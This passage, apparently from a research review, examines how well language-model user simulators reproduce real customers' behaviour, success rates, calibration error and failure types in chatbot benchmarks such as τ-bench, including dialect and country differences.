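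When something goes wrong, people tend to become blunt. In one airline task, the chatbot opened the wrong booking. The participant objected and then repeated "Wrong reservation". In the same task, GPT-4o apologised and asked the chatbot to add three bags to a booking the chatbot had just said was for a different route. Overall, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, more than twice as often as people.

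This last figure is weaker evidence than the example suggests, because the programs counted phrases in all messages, whether or not the chatbot had made a mistake. The person exchanging the luggage asked for the same set "just in red instead". "Instead" is on the list of phrases that signal a change of approach, but nothing had gone wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the measure shows how common such phrases are, not how users respond to a particular mistake.

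Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared how real and simulated users respond when an assistant challenges or endorses something the user believes. From WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, Huang selected 1,777 in which this happened. A simulator read each conversation up to and including the assistant's challenge or endorsement, then wrote the user's next message. A language model labelled whether each real or simulated message pushed back.

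| Who wrote the next message | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The two Claude rows come from a subset of about 195 conversations, in which real users behaved much as they did overall. Most of these simulators argued more than people did, so simulated users are not always too agreeable. Customer service may bring out agreeableness more than a discussion of opinions does, and these models were also newer than most of those in the τ-bench study.

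GPT-6 Luna's replies depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed the user's view, Luna pushed back in 16.2% of cases where a language model judged the view correct and 58.1% where it judged the view wrong. Real users pushed back in 7.2% and 12.2% of these cases. Luna therefore often argued against the opinion it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, the user believed that, as seen from outside, nothing can ever fall into a black hole, and the assistant partly agreed. The real user repeated the argument, while Luna explained why it was mistaken.

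The gap between Luna and real users depends on how one labels the messages. After a challenge, 21.2% of Luna's messages claimed that the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ..."), but in about half of the ones Huang had checked, the user was really insisting. Counting 30% to 50% of the misreading claims as pushback shrinks the gap in sensitivity from 12 points to between 5 and 8. Labels from one other language model showed a gap in the same direction, and labels from another showed almost none. No human labelled the messages by Huang's definitions. The test also covers only users who replied, but some real users leave when an assistant disagrees with them.

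### The same gap in other conversations

Participants on Prolific were playing a part, so their acting could explain some of the difference, but comparisons with real users make it an unlikely explanation for the main findings on style. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* presents realsim, a framework that compares real and simulated conversations on eight dimensions: length, intent, feedback, emotion, readability and vocabulary, personal information, knowledge, and errors. The real conversations cover 16 subjects, from travel planning to mental health. For each conversation, a simulator received a summary of the user's task and talked to GPT-4o-mini. The seven simulators were UserLM and two versions each of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3, one told only to be a human user and one given a persona suited to the task.

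Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average. The prompted simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102, and UserLM wrote 90. The prompted simulators also gave more positive feedback and shared more personal information. Personas made this worse, and for GPT-5.2 the distance from real users on personal information (0 means identical percentages) rose from 58.0 with the generic prompt to 91.5 with the persona.

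Some gaps were much smaller, though. GPT-5.2 with a persona was closer to real users on emotion than UserLM was, and GPT-5.2 with the generic prompt triggered a grammar checker slightly more often than people did. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 triggered it less than a third as often. UserLM was closer to real users than the prompted models were on most dimensions, but its developers had trained it on WildChat, which also supplied some of the real conversations.

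The simulators also adapted the length of their messages poorly to the subject. People write more about some subjects than others, but the four GPT simulators' message lengths had little or no correlation with people's across the 16 subjects (between −0.02 and 0.22).

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found starker differences when 146 people and a simulator asked assistants for help with travel, recipes, gifts and learning a skill. They collected 2,124 conversations with people and 1,856 with simulated users, and used GPT-4o to classify them.

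| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a polite tone | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Conversations with only positive feedback | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| Conversations where the user promised to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |
| Tokens per user message | 37 | 178 |
| Turns per conversation | 4.4 | 3.8 |

These politeness figures describe whole conversations, so they aren't comparable with the τ-bench percentages for single messages. People also tended to build up a plan step by step, whereas the simulator more often asked for a complete plan at the start. But both groups usually covered a plan broadly before going into detail, and both ended up with advice that GPT-4o rated as useful.

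The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. The simulated users always talked to GPT models, while people might get Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek. People also worked on 79 versions of the tasks, and the simulated users on 22. These differences could explain a gap of a fraction of a turn in conversation length, but could hardly explain a 95-point gap in politeness.

Averages for single features can miss unusual combinations of behaviour. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, therefore compared whole populations of users. They took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A language model described how each user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and responded. The researchers then sorted the descriptions into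 500 clusters of similar behaviour and compared P, the share of real users in each cluster, with Q, the share of simulated users:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), with M = ½(P + Q).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how differently real and simulated users are spread over the clusters, with 0 meaning they are spread in the same way. Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 0.411 on writing (UserLM-8B).

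The simulators came fairly close to real users on requests and background information, but were further off on style and the kinds of conversational move people make. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, most messages in the terse, businesslike clusters came from real users, while most in the clusters full of greetings, thanks and enthusiasm came from simulated users.

The size of the gap between simulated and real users depends heavily on the method. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users, which they attribute to the shared wording and subject matter. Comparing descriptions seems better for studying behaviour. In a small check, people shown three descriptions picked out the one from a different cluster 86.7% of the time.

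### Can a reader tell the difference?

In *VISTA*, Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026) asked four graduate students to read the user's side of 300 conversations with an education company's support agent and mark each user as a human, a bot or unclear. Real customers had written the user's messages in 75 conversations. GPT-5.4 had written them in the rest, 75 with each of three simulators. One simulator could click through the company's website, another could look up account details through tools, and a hybrid could do both.

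The readers took the hybrid for a human 6.3% more often than the website-only simulator and 18.7% more often than the tools-only one. These figures rank the simulators but don't show that any of them passed as a customer. In a separate test, two graduate students rated the hybrid's human-likeness at 2.26 out of 3 on education conversations and 2.04 on shopping ones, where 2 means somewhat human-like with occasional awkwardness.

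An example from *VISTA* shows how a simulated user's oversharing can hide an agent's fault. A shopping agent asked for an order number. When the hybrid simulator gave only the number, the agent wrongly concluded that the order didn't exist. The website-only simulator also gave, unasked, other account details it had found while looking for the number, and the agent completed the return. Lu and colleagues selected this pair because the outcomes differed, so it doesn't show how often oversharing hides a fault.

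Readers in other tests have given similar reasons for spotting simulated users. In *TRACER* (2026), a study of simulated customer-service users, readers cited too much information at once in 78% to 87% of cases for the ordinary language models. They cited a lack of human imperfections, such as typos and unfinished sentences, in more than 93% of cases for the Gemini and Doubao models.

Newer models haven't solved the problem. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, ran simulated conversations through three automatic detectors and counted a conversation as passing if at least one detector rated it as probably human. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the prompted assistants, passed in 10.2% of conversations, while a model they had trained for the purpose passed in 71.8%. The test is demanding in one respect, because a detector can catch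 a simulator by details that don't affect the chatbot, such as punctuation.

### Why would a language model make such a polite customer?

A language model first learns to predict text of all kinds, including rude and careless text. Its developers then post-train it by rewarding helpful, complete and courteous replies. Many researchers suspect that these habits persist when the model is prompted to play a customer. Mehri and colleagues found some direct evidence of this on writing tasks, where the version of Qwen3.5-4B without post-training behaved more like real users than the post-trained version did. This evidence comes from one small model and one kind of task.

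Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the habit inside a model, mainly Qwen 3.5 9B. They had it reflect on 720 real conversations, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. Each time they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They then took the average difference:

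v = average of [h(user) − h(assistant)],

where h is the activation at one layer of the network. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so the subject matter should mostly cancel out and leave a direction, v, that represents being the user.

Adding a multiple of v, the user direction, to the activations made the model write more like a user, even though its prompt didn't ask it to play one. At the layer where this worked best, the average score for brevity, informality and gradual release of information rose from 1.5 to 3.8 out of 5. Steering in the opposite direction lowered it to about 1.05. For a request about assembling furniture, steering towards the user produced two short sentences, while steering away produced a paragraph about inventories and pre-drilled holes. The user direction also pointed away from most of 20 traits typical of assistants, especially being accommodating,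 rational and cooperative, though the relationships were modest.

The model therefore represents a user as somewhat different from its usual role, and by default it writes more like the assistant. In longer simulated conversations, activation along the user direction also declined from turn to turn, so a simulator may slip back towards the assistant role. Jeong and colleagues didn't compare the model with a version without post-training, so the experiment doesn't establish that post-training caused the tendency.

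Effort may also play a part. Having every fact from the start does not fully explain why simulators front-load, because the Prolific participants could see the same facts and still typed fragments. Each extra word takes a person time to type, so it is natural to wait and see whether the chatbot needs the order number, but a language model has no such reason to be brief.

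## Does a system succeed as often with simulated users as with people?

GPT-5.2 completed the task in 63.6% of conversations (315 of 495) when people played the customers in the Prolific study. Zhou and colleagues also tested the same agent on the same τ-bench tasks with 31 simulators, 27 of them general-purpose models. Most of those 27 produced a higher success rate than people, up to 77.8%. A developer who tested only with the simulator at the top of that range would expect the agent to fail fewer than one customer in four, but it failed more than one in three when people played the customers.

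Chance alone can't explain a gap of 14 points, because two sets of 495 conversations with the same underlying success rate would usually differ by only two or three. But 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, so luck probably raised it somewhat. All the simulators are compared with the same human baseline, which has a margin of error of about four points either way. If these participants happened to do slightly worse than others would have, every simulator would seem easier than it really is compared with people.

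Zhou and colleagues call the simulated version an "easy mode" for the agent and attribute this to the habits described in the previous section, such as volunteering information and cooperating when the agent makes a mistake. That is plausible, since a chatbot that has every detail after two messages has fewer chances to go wrong. But the experiment didn't vary one habit at a time, so it can't show which habits raise the success rate or whether they account for the whole gap.

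### Simulators that make the agent look worse

The four simulators specially trained to write like users or play characters all produced success rates below the human one. Zhou and colleagues think this is because these models are bad at following instructions for a complicated role, not because they are more realistic and therefore harder to satisfy. If a simulated Nora never mentions the lamp, the return fails however good the chatbot is. Some models even lost track of which role they were playing, and UserLM-8B sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

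They also point to these models' low scores on the User-Sim Index. The argument is strong for HumanLM-opinion, which had the lowest score of all (46.9), but weaker for CoSER-8B, which scored 67.2, slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A later experiment in *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) gives firmer support. It reran the tasks from 483 of the Prolific conversations with other simulators, again using GPT-5.2 as the agent. With UserLM-8B as the customer, the agent succeeded in 22% of conversations, and the share of failures caused by the user was 54 percentage points higher than with people.

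Small general-purpose models can have the same effect. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a paper about training a better simulator, tested two small Qwen models that had not been adapted to simulate users. The agent's success rate was well below its rate with people when either of these models played the user, and far above it when three of the strongest models of 2026 did.

| Source | Who played the customer | Agent's success rate |
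|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | People | 63.6% |
| | Highest of 31 simulators | 77.8% |
| Kantharuban and Mueller | People | 61% |
| | GPT-5.4 Mini | 70% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 40% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 40% |
| | UserLM-8B | 22% |
| Phan and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% to 84.4% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 48.7% |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | 47.6% |

The two figures for human users come from nearly the same conversations. Kantharuban and Mueller gave the airline and retail sets equal weight although there are more retail tasks, which probably explains most of the difference.

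Phan and colleagues compare the rates of over 82% with the human rate of 63.6% and conclude that strong models make the tasks much too easy. They name GPT-5.5 as the agent, but the human rate comes from people using GPT-5.2. A newer agent would probably do better with people too, so the real gap is likely to be smaller than the 19 to 21 points they report. The mismatch also affects their result for simulators trained for the role, which all came within 10.3 points of 63.6% in their comparison. If GPT-5.5 is the better agent, an accurate simulator should have produced a rate above 63.6%.

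In these results, the agent mostly succeeds more often with users simulated by capable models than with people, and less often with users simulated by weak ones. A tester therefore can't correct simulated results by subtracting a fixed number of points from each.

### Expected calibration error

Kantharuban and Mueller use the term outcome calibration for the question of whether simulated users lead to the same successes and failures as people. Comparing two overall success rates is a crude test of it, because a simulator that is too easy on some tasks and too hard on others can still get the average right. *Lost in Simulation* therefore adapted a measure that researchers had used to check whether a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is correct. The expected calibration error sorts the tasks into levels of difficulty and compares the two success rates within each level:

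ECE = Σᵢ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people on tasks at level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations that fall into that level.

Suppose a shop collects 100 conversations with people on three levels of task.

| Level | Conversations with people | Success with people | Success with simulated users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
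| Hard | 30 | 35% | 20% | 15 |
| Medium | 40 | 50% | 60% | 10 |
| Easy | 30 | 85% | 90% | 5 |

The ECE is 0.3 × 15 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 10 points, or 0.10. Under the same weights, the overall success rate is 56% with people and 57% with simulated users. The simulator's errors almost cancel in the average, but they would no longer do so if the shop's customers began to make mostly hard requests.

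Because the formula ignores the direction of each gap, the ECE can't be negative, and random variation always pushes it up. Groups of people in the Prolific study differed from one another by 0.081, so a simulator can't reasonably be expected to score 0. The result also depends on how the tester decides which tasks are hard. Zhou and colleagues used each task's average success rate across all their simulators, based on up to 93 conversations. *Lost in Simulation* used five conversations per task, and this difference greatly affects the result.

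### The four-country study

*Lost in Simulation* ran all 115 retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both the agent and the customer. The researchers grouped the tasks into six difficulty levels by number of successes, from zero to five, and picked three tasks from each level, 18 in all. In one of the hardest tasks, a customer wants to swap a 500 ml water bottle for a 1,000 ml one and will accept a different material if necessary. In one of the easiest, a customer wants to change a desk lamp to the cheapest one available, put the difference on a gift card and hear the total refund.

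About 340 people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then did the tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. Each person did four tasks in random order, two from the three harder levels and two from the three easier ones. The researchers replaced the customers' names with codes and removed descriptions of their character, so that neither people nor simulators would act out a personality. They also supplied an opening line containing the customer's email address. This spared participants most of the identification trouble that slowed people down in the air-purifier example, and may have made the two kinds of user more alike.

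The researchers looked at US participants first because they expected language models to resemble them most closely. The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with these participants, and the ECE was 15.1 points. Simulated success on the same 18 tasks was 50.0% by design, because the set had three tasks at each simulated success rate of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%.

The gaps were especially large at two levels. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users three times out of five, it succeeded with 39.0% of people instead of 60%. The researchers concluded that simulated users make the agent look worse than it is on the hardest tasks and better than it is on moderately difficult ones. The January preprint of *Lost in Simulation* includes this conclusion, as does the abstract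 of the version the ACL conference published in July 2026.

For the overall rate to be 45.2%, the agent must have succeeded with about 50% of people at the other four levels, compared with 60% of simulated users. The ECE of 15.1 implies an average gap of almost the same size when direction is ignored, so nearly all the gaps at these levels must be in the same direction. The agent therefore did better with people only on the hardest tasks and generally did worse with them on the rest.

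### How much of this is regression to the mean?

Some of this pattern would appear even if people and simulated users were interchangeable, because of regression to the mean. A task with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so the tasks with no successes in five runs include some that are difficult but possible. When those tasks are tried again, with either people or simulated users, the average success rate should be above 0%, and for tasks that succeeded all five times it should be below 100%.

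A simple estimate of its size assumes that, before the five runs, every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely for a task. This assumption is called a uniform prior. After k successes in five runs, the expected success rate on a new attempt is then

(k + 1) ÷ (5 + 2).

This is 1 ÷ 7, or about 14%, for a task with no successes and 4 ÷ 7, or about 57%, for a task with three. The table compares these expectations with the results for US participants.

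| Tasks | Simulated rate used in the study | Expected on new simulated runs | With people | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No successes in five runs | 0% | 14.3% | 30.8% | +16.5 |
| Three successes | 60% | 57.1% | 39.0% | −18.1 |
| Other four levels, average | 60% | 57.1% | about 50% | −7 |

With a uniform prior, regression to the mean explains nearly half of the gap on the hardest tasks and very little of the gap on the moderate ones. However, the agent succeeded 67.8% of the time over all 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the customer, so a typical task is easier than that prior assumes. A prior with that average and the same weight gives expected success rates of about 19% on the hardest tasks and 62% on the moderate ones. The unexplained gap then shrinks to 11 points on the hardest tasks and grows to 23 on the moderate ones. The claim that simulation overestimates success on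 moderate tasks is therefore better supported than the claim that it underestimates success on the hardest ones.

Even that half rests on only three tasks. With so few, the true average at a level could easily be seven to ten points from the expected value, so the unexplained gaps are only about one to two standard errors. The researchers also singled out these two levels from six because their gaps were the largest. The gaps are some evidence, but far from proof, that simulators misjudge tasks at particular levels of difficulty.

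The ECE has the same problem. If people and simulated users had exactly the same chance of success on every task, regression to the mean would still produce an ECE of about 8.6 points under the uniform prior. Chance variation from having three tasks per level raises that to roughly 11. So only a few of the 15.1 points are clear evidence that people and simulators differ.

Choosing the tasks with one set of runs and measuring the simulated success rates with another would have avoided this. The researchers reran the 18 tasks four times, once with the less polite prompt and three times with a simulated customer given a name and city from India, Kenya or Nigeria. The agent succeeded in 46.7%, 55.6%, 51.1% and 47.8% of conversations, an average of 50.3%. The overall simulated rate of 50% therefore seems sound, as does the gap of about five points from US participants. But each time the researchers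 re-sorted the tasks into levels using the new results, which brought the regression problem back.

### Dialect, age and country

At every age, the agent had a lower success rate and a higher expected calibration error (ECE) with American speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than with speakers of standard American English.

| Age | Success, standard English | Success, AAVE | ECE, standard English | ECE, AAVE |
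|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

For speakers of standard American English, the average success rate is within a point of the simulated 50.0%, and the ECE of 11.7 is about what regression to the mean and three tasks per level would produce alone. These results give little reason to think that GPT-4o misrepresented this group. For AAVE speakers, the agent's success rate is more than ten points below the simulated rate. Regression to the mean can't explain why their ECE is so much higher, since both groups did the same tasks and were compared with the same simulated results.

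After the researchers controlled for differences such as age and education, the odds of success were still about 1.8 times higher for speakers of standard American English. The gap between the groups grew with age, from 8 points among participants under 35 to nearly 19 among those 55 and over. In the older group, the odds differed by a factor of about 3.5, but this estimate is uncertain because it is based on only about 88 conversations with AAVE speakers.

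The study can't show that dialect itself caused the failures, because every AAVE speaker in it was Black and every standard English speaker was white, and the groups may differ in other ways that affect a chat with a shop. Message length and politeness don't explain the failures either, since the two groups wrote almost the same number of words per message (12.4 and 12.6) and used polite expressions about equally often.

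The overall US figure of 45.2% also depends on the mix of speakers. The researchers recruited the two groups in similar numbers, which lets them compare the groups but doesn't match the country's population. With nine speakers of standard English for every AAVE speaker, the average would have been about 49.5%, almost the same as with simulated users. A simulator can therefore be accurate for the average customer and still miss a large problem for a minority.

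Young participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria had success rates between those of the two American groups of the same age. In all these groups, simulated users made the agent look better than it was on easy tasks. Regression to the mean would produce part of this effect. The researchers report that simulated users matched AAVE speakers and Indian participants least well.

Giving the simulator a local name and city didn't reliably help. The ECE improved by 7.9 points for India, worsened by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. With Indian and Kenyan identities, the agent's simulated success rates (55.6% and 51.1%) were higher than its rate with young people from any country in the study. The conversations contained no obvious local expressions or cultural references, so the instruction may have had little effect, and the new sorting of tasks could have caused much of the change in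 ECE.

### How close do the best simulators come?

The strongest evidence in favour of simulated users comes from the Prolific study, whose difficulty levels are much less noisy. GPT-4o, the simulator that *Lost in Simulation* used, had an ECE of 0.096 there, not far above the 0.081 between groups of people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human figure, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B came within 0.01 of it. The median for the 27 general-purpose models was 0.123, about 0.04 worse than the human figure.

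This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the best of 31 scores is partly luck and a tester would have had no reason in advance to choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet over GPT-5.1, which scored 0.172. The comparison also covers only one agent. GPT-3.5-turbo did far worse, scoring 0.339. Since no simulator raised the agent's overall success rate by more than about 14 points, a gap that large must include many tasks on which the agent did much worse with GPT-3.5-turbo than with people.

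Newer models don't seem to be better simulators. Phan and colleagues report an ECE of 0.188 for GPT-5.5, 0.192 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.208 for Claude Opus 5, though all three are probably inflated because the simulators talked to a newer agent than the people did. Their own simulator, MIMESIS-9B, scored 0.069, which is better than the figure between groups of people. That score is also hard to interpret, because MIMESIS may be reproducing how people fared with the older agent while talking to the newer one. The simulator Sotopia-7B is another example of how averages can mislead. Its overall success rate was within 10.3 points of the human rate, but its ECE was 0.202.

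A simulator with a low ECE still may not predict which conversations will succeed. Kantharuban and Mueller paired each human conversation with a simulated one on the same task and measured how often the outcomes agreed. For successes, their score is

F1 = 2 × (tasks that succeeded both times) ÷ (successes with people + successes with simulated users).

They calculated the same score for failures and averaged the two. With the standard prompt, the result was 0.56 for GPT-5.4 Mini, 0.56 for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and 0.50 for Llama 3.1 8B. If the outcomes with simulators were unrelated to those with people, the scores would be about 0.48 to 0.50, given the success rates. Two people who attempt the same task often get different results, so even a perfect simulator would score well below 1. But these simulators did only slightly better than chance at reproducing the outcome of a particular conversation,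 including GPT-5.4 Mini, whose overall success rate was within nine points of the human one.

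## Do the same things go wrong?

Developers read failed conversations to find out what to fix. If a chatbot fails for different reasons with people and with simulated users, a simulated test can lead them to fix the wrong thing, even if it measures the success rate accurately.

### An early attempt to simulate mistakes

Researchers were simulating users' mistakes well before language models could play customers. In *Memo*, Möller, Englert and colleagues (2006) proposed replacing the real users in usability tests of spoken dialogue systems with simulations based on errors they had observed people make. Some of these errors start with the system, such as when it misrecognizes a word. Others are users' slips or wrong ideas about how the system works. A user may give a command that the system only accepts at another point in the dialogue, ask for something it can't do, or name an item in a list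 when the system requires its number.

Engelbrecht (2008) describes the resulting software in *MeMo Workbench for Semi-Automated Usability Testing*. The tester models the dialogue system as a set of states, with conditions for moving between them. The program searches for sequences of steps that complete a task, then generates deviations from them that depend on the system and the type of user. The tester can specify traits such as age, anxiety, hearing impairment or familiarity with technology, and hand-written rules turn these into probabilities of particular actions.

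To check the method, its developers invited older and younger people to try two versions of a smart-home control system that offered help in different ways, and ran the same test with simulated users. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019) summarize the results in *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*. A statistical model predicted the simulated users' ratings from features of their conversations, and these ratings led to the same conclusions as the real ones. Younger users rated the system higher than older users did, and older users preferred the version without "dynamic" help. The simulation also reproduced the relative size of measures such as the rate of misunderstood concepts, though not always their absolute values. It was poor at predicting what a person would do next in a conversation.

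This was encouraging, but two correct comparisons are weak evidence, since guessing would get both right one time in four. The rules also already contained the developers' beliefs about how older users behave. Work on MeMo continued for years, and Hillmann (2018) presented the workbench in *MeMo Platform for Automatic Usability Evaluation*. Today's prompted simulators, by contrast, are usually told what the customer wants but not which mistakes to make, so they make a human mistake only if the language model happens to make it too.

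### Which errors does the agent make?

*Lost in Simulation* sorted the errors in its τ-bench conversations into four types. An argument error is the right action with a wrong detail, which in Nora's task would be refunding the wrong card. A missing action would be never filing the return, and an extra action would be cancelling another of her orders. An output error would be failing to tell her the $112.70 total. One conversation can contain several types.

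| Who played the customer | Missing action | Argument error | Output error | Extra action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | 32.2% | 31.4% | 5.6% |
| US, standard English | 18.5% | 25.2% | 16.2% | 9.5% |
| US, AAVE | 23.0% | 39.0% | 15.5% | 10.7% |
| India | 18.2% | 33.3% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Kenya | 17.2% | 38.5% | 23.6% | 7.8% |
| Nigeria | 22.3% | 33.8% | 21.7% | 10.8% |

The researchers conclude that the agent carried out tasks more completely and efficiently with simulated users but made more output errors. The table supports this only weakly. For argument errors and missing actions, the rates with simulated users fall within the range of the human groups. The rate of extra actions is lower than in any human group, but 5.6% is probably five of 90 conversations (18 tasks run five times each), and two more would have matched the rate for Kenya.

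The difference in output errors is larger. However, the 31.4% figure is 11 out of 35 conversations, since no share of 90 rounds to it. This suggests that the researchers counted only the seven or so tasks in which the agent has to tell the customer something specific. With so few conversations, the standard error is about eight points, and the human groups in the table are 8 to 16 points lower. The gap may be real, but a larger test is needed to confirm it.

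The agent made output errors about equally often with AAVE speakers and American speakers of standard English, but it made argument errors in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of those with standard English speakers. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 45.8% and 23.2%. So when the agent failed AAVE speakers, it often took the right kind of action but with the wrong item, order or payment method. When GPT-4o played the user, the argument error rate was 32.2%, about halfway between the two groups, so a developer who tested only with GPT-4o would not have seen this difference.

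### Who was at fault?

An error in the shop's records doesn't show who caused it. If Nora names the wrong card and the chatbot uses it, the program that checks the database records an argument error by the chatbot. The researchers therefore read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, matched for task difficulty, and judged who was responsible for each failure.

| Responsible for the failure | With simulated users | With people |
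|---|---|---|
| Agent | 22 (48.9%) | 11 (24.5%) |
| User | 18 (40.0%) | 28 (62.2%) |
| Both | 1 (2.2%) | 5 (11.1%) |
| Something else | 4 (8.9%) | 1 (2.2%) |

If the agent were at fault equally often with both kinds of user, chance would produce a gap this large less than 2% of the time. The labelling is a bigger worry than the sample size, because the researchers did it themselves and GPT-4o's politeness would have made its conversations easy to recognise. A labeller who expected simulated users to follow instructions precisely might have been quicker to blame the agent in those conversations.

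If the labels are right, a developer who reads only simulated failures will misjudge what needs work. About half of those failures are the agent's own mistakes, such as choosing the wrong item or forgetting to state a total, so the developer would naturally try to improve its use of tools. When people play the customer, most failures start with the customer misunderstanding something, being ambiguous or doing only part of what the task requires. Better tool use won't help much with these. The agent needs to ask whether there is anything else to return, spell out the choices, and notice when a customer approves something that doesn't match their earlier request.

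The developer would also overestimate the benefit of a repair. Suppose a repair prevents half of the failures that are the agent's fault alone. In this study, the agent failed in 50% of conversations with simulated users and about 55% with US participants. If the 45 conversations of each kind are typical, the repair would cut the failure rate to about 38% with simulated users but only to about 48% with US participants. These figures are rough because the researchers chose the conversations to match in difficulty, not to represent all failures.

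The simulator was at fault in 18 of its 45 failed conversations. Those 18 reveal little about the agent, but a developer has to read them to find that out.

### Two studies disagree about blame

Kantharuban and Mueller labelled failures in a similar way for 483 of the Prolific conversations, in which people talked to GPT-5.2. They had GPT-5.6 Terra read each failed conversation, along with the task and its success criteria, and name the main cause. A researcher corrected the labels and revised the categories over three batches of 100 failures, changing only one label in the last batch. That low number of corrections may overstate the labels' accuracy, because seeing the model's answer first is likely to influence a reviewer.

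By these labels, people caused 21% of the failures, compared with 62.2% in *Lost in Simulation*. The newer agent doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-5.2 should make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, which would leave users responsible for a larger share of the failures. Zhou and colleagues had screened out careless participants, which may explain part of the difference. Kantharuban and Mueller also had a separate category for faults in the test environment, such as reaching the limit on conversation length.

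Much of the difference probably comes from how each study assigned blame. In one of the paper's examples, a customer falsely says that the airline cancelled a flight, and the agent refunds it without checking. In another, a customer gives a user ID, a first name and a zip code but not the last name the agent keeps asking for, and the conversation gets stuck. The paper counts both as the agent's failures, because it could have checked the flight and could have found the last name in the user ID. Someone looking for the first mistake could have blamed the customer in both cases.

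The two studies also differ on whether simulated users cause too few failures or too many. In *Lost in Simulation*, the simulated user was at fault less often than people were. Kantharuban and Mueller found that, when playing the customer with only the standard prompt, Llama 3.1 8B caused 35% of the failures, GPT-5.4 Mini 29% and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite 9%, compared with 21% for people. It is therefore too early to say that simulation generally hides users' mistakes, because the result depends on the simulator and the labelling.

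The labels do show how misleading a raw success rate can be. With Gemini as the customer, the agent completed only 40% of tasks. Leaving out failures caused by the user or the test environment, its success rate was 84%, compared with 75% when people played the customer, calculated the same way. Since Gemini caused few of the labelled failures, most of the gap between 40% and 84% must come from failures that the paper attributes to the test environment or doesn't classify. A developer who saw only the 40% would probably have looked for faults in the agent.

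### Does the same failure happen on the same task?

Kantharuban and Mueller divided failures into 16 kinds, 12 of which are mistakes by the agent. For example, an agent may needlessly transfer the customer to a human, misstate the shop's policy, or do things in the wrong order. In one conversation, the agent changed an item in an order before changing the address, and the shop's system then blocked the address change. Filing Nora's kettle before asking about the lamp would be the same kind of failure.

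They then took the tasks on which the agent had caused both the person's conversation and the simulated one to fail, and checked whether the failures were of the same kind. To compute their score, the macro-F1, they applied the F1 formula from the previous section to each kind of failure, counting failures of that kind instead of successes, and took the plain average. A rare kind of failure therefore counts as much as a common one. Here is an invented example with ten tasks.

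| Kind of failure | With people | With simulated users | Both times | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong detail in an action | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Needless transfer to a human | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Wrong account of the policy | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |

The macro-F1 is (0.67 + 0.29 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.32.

A second measure, the total variation distance (TVD), ignores which task each failure happened on and compares only the overall mix:

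TVD = ½ × Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the share of failures with people that are of kind i, and qᵢ is the share with simulated users. It is 0 when the mixes are identical and 1 when they have no kind of failure in common. In the example, the shares are 50%, 30% and 20% with people and 40%, 40% and 20% with simulated users, so the TVD is 0.10. The simulator gets the mix nearly right while often getting the individual tasks wrong. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know which kind of failure to work on first, but not for one who wants to know which requests are risky.

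The next table shows results for simulators given only the benchmark's standard prompt. A later section covers the paper's main subject, CUE, a method for making simulators behave more like particular people.

| Simulator | Macro-F1, who was at fault | Macro-F1, kind of agent failure | Pairs behind the previous column | TVD, mix of agent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.22 | 117 | 0.36 |
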